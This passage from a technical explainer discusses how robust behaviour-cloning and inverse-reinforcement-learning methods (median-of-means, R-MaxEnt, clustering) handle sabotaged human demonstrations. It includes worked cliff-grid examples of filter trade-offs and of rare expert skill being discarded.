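The experiments are more encouraging. Liu and colleagues replaced up to 20% of the expert's actions with extreme or random ones on four simulated robots, and the robust method did nearly as well as ordinary cloning did on clean data. But these replacements were crude, and an unrestricted adversary could choose actions that look much more like the expert's.

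An average over the expert's moves can also hide a serious failure in a rare state. If only one in a thousand of the expert's moves is made at the cliff edge, a policy that is completely wrong there adds at most 0.001 to the average squared distance.

Using the median in maximum entropy IRL would create a different problem. Suppose a tenth of the trips are hostile and take the short route, and 1.8% of the honest trips take it too. About 31% of random batches of three then contain at least one short trip, so the median batch contains none. This removes the attack's effect, but it also removes the rare honest short trips, so the inferred penalty grows without limit, as it does with flawless demonstrators.

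### Keeping the demonstrations that agree

Hussein, Crowe and colleagues, in *Robust Behavior Cloning with Adversarial Demonstration Detection*, judge whole demonstrations instead of single moves. Their method, R-MaxEnt, gives each demonstration a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to the number of demonstrations the designer thinks are trustworthy. For any set of weights, the method finds the highest-entropy policy that matches the weighted feature counts. It then looks for the weights that minimize this entropy, on the assumption that good demonstrations agree with one another.

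Suppose the cliff grid has six demonstrations, four by the long route and two by the short one, and the designer trusts four. Giving all the weight to the long routes produces a policy that always takes the long route, with an entropy of zero. Replacing one of them with a short route raises the entropy to 0.56, so the method keeps the four long routes. But trusting too few demonstrations is not safe. If the designer trusts only two, a pair of long routes and a pair of short routes both have an entropy of zero, and the method can't determine which pair is better.

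Hussein and colleagues tested R-MaxEnt on two standard control problems, getting a car out of a valley and swinging up a two-part pendulum. They used six demonstrations for each problem and created bad ones by reversing the expert's actions. When two of the six were bad, R-MaxEnt gave them a weight of 0 and the good ones a weight of 1. GAIL and two related methods did better than R-MaxEnt when all six were good, but they used 1.5 million simulated moves.

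In another test, three people made tea 36 times in their own preferred order, and the researchers added demonstrations that left out an ingredient. R-MaxEnt's accuracy held steady until the bad demonstrations outnumbered the good ones, while ordinary cloning became less accurate as bad demonstrations were added. However, leaving out the tea bag is an obvious error, and the test wasn't designed for hidden sabotage.

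### Looking for attackers in clusters

Alipanah made a preliminary attempt to separate an attacker's demonstrations from an expert's without labels. A neural network compressed each demonstration into 64 numbers for Four Rooms or 128 for CliffWorld, and learned to reconstruct the original actions from them. Alipanah then plotted the compressed demonstrations in two dimensions to see whether the two kinds formed separate groups.

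In Four Rooms, the attackers' demonstrations were grouped separately from the expert's, though attackers with a smaller epsilon lay closer to the expert's group. In CliffWorld, the groups overlapped, and the expert's own demonstrations split into several clusters. Detection therefore looked harder in CliffWorld, where attacks had done more damage.

Alipanah didn't report how many attackers an automatic rule would catch, or how many expert demonstrations it would wrongly remove. The plots were coloured by who had really made each demonstration, which a designer wouldn't know. Even if the clusters were perfectly separate, someone would have to decide which one to trust. Alipanah and Pant found that the attackers who are hardest to spot tend to do less harm, but this finding applies only to average return in the original environment.

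The methods make very different assumptions:

| Method | What it assumes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Watching several environments | Everyone has the same reward and plans in a known way | People's biases are unknown |
| Asking for more demonstrations | People respond honestly, and the list of features is complete | Everyone shares a false belief, or someone lies |
| Median-of-means | Most moves are good, and at least two thirds for the guarantee | Most people make the same error |
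| R-MaxEnt | The number of trustworthy demonstrations is known, and they agree | Good demonstrators use different methods |
| Clustering | Good and bad demonstrations look different | Attackers imitate the expert closely |

Estimating skill or ranking attempts also needs some outside judgement or assumption about quality. None of these methods can rely on an honest majority if that majority is mistaken about the fence.

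### When the demonstrator knows the filter

A saboteur who knows how a filter works can adapt to it, so filtering becomes a game between the learner and the saboteur. Suppose 100 people each record ten trips on the cliff grid. Ninety are careful and honest, and take the short route on 1.8% of their trips, while the other ten are saboteurs. The learner discards everyone whose share of short trips is above a cut-off, so the saboteurs take the short route exactly as often as the cut-off allows.

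| Highest share allowed | What saboteurs do | Inferred edge penalty | Chance of discarding a careless but honest person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | Always take the short route | 1.51 | 0% |
| 20% | Take it twice in ten trips | 1.82 | 53% |
| 10% | Take it once in ten trips | 1.93 | 80% |
| 0% | Never take it | No finite value | 96% |

The careless person in the last column has a beta of 0.25 and takes the short route on 27% of trips. None of the ninety honest people in the example is that careless, but a real group would probably include some.

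The 20% cut-off works fairly well. It catches no saboteurs, but it forces them to behave better, and the inferred penalty is high enough to keep the robot away from the edge on the second grid. A stricter cut-off brings the inferred penalty closer to the true value of 2 but discards more honest people. With a cut-off of zero, the saboteurs can do no harm with short trips, but the learner no longer has evidence about the size of the penalty.

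Alipanah suggests building this contest into maximum entropy IRL, so that the learner chooses a reward that performs well even under the worst choice of demonstrations. It is hard to decide which choices to allow, because a learner that assumes saboteurs can do anything has no reason to trust any recording, while one that assumes they can do very little is unprepared for a real attack.

### Rare skill and good disguises

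Filters usually treat unusual demonstrations as suspect, but an expert may be unusual because they know something that others don't. In the tea-making task, R-MaxEnt could discard a demonstrator who had found a better method, because that person disagrees with everyone else. Liu and colleagues similarly criticize methods that repeatedly reduce the weight of moves the current policy predicts badly. Such methods can discard informative moves and strengthen bad moves that started with a high weight.

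Suppose one of fifty people on the cliff grid finds a tunnel that reaches the goal in 5 steps without crossing any edge cells, for a return of −5. That is twice as good as the long route everyone else takes, but the tunnel's feature counts differ from the long route's by 5 units. The attacker who mixed short and inland routes had an average return of −12.24 and stayed within 1 unit of the expert's feature counts. A filter that removes everyone more than 3 units from the majority would therefore remove the person who found the tunnel and keep the attacker.

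No other cut-off can fix this, because any cut-off strict enough to exclude the attacker's recordings also excludes the tunnel. The designer could instead set unusual demonstrations aside and test them under supervision. A single trip through the tunnel would show that it is a good route. But this check would miss the attacker's recordings, which aren't unusual enough to be set aside.
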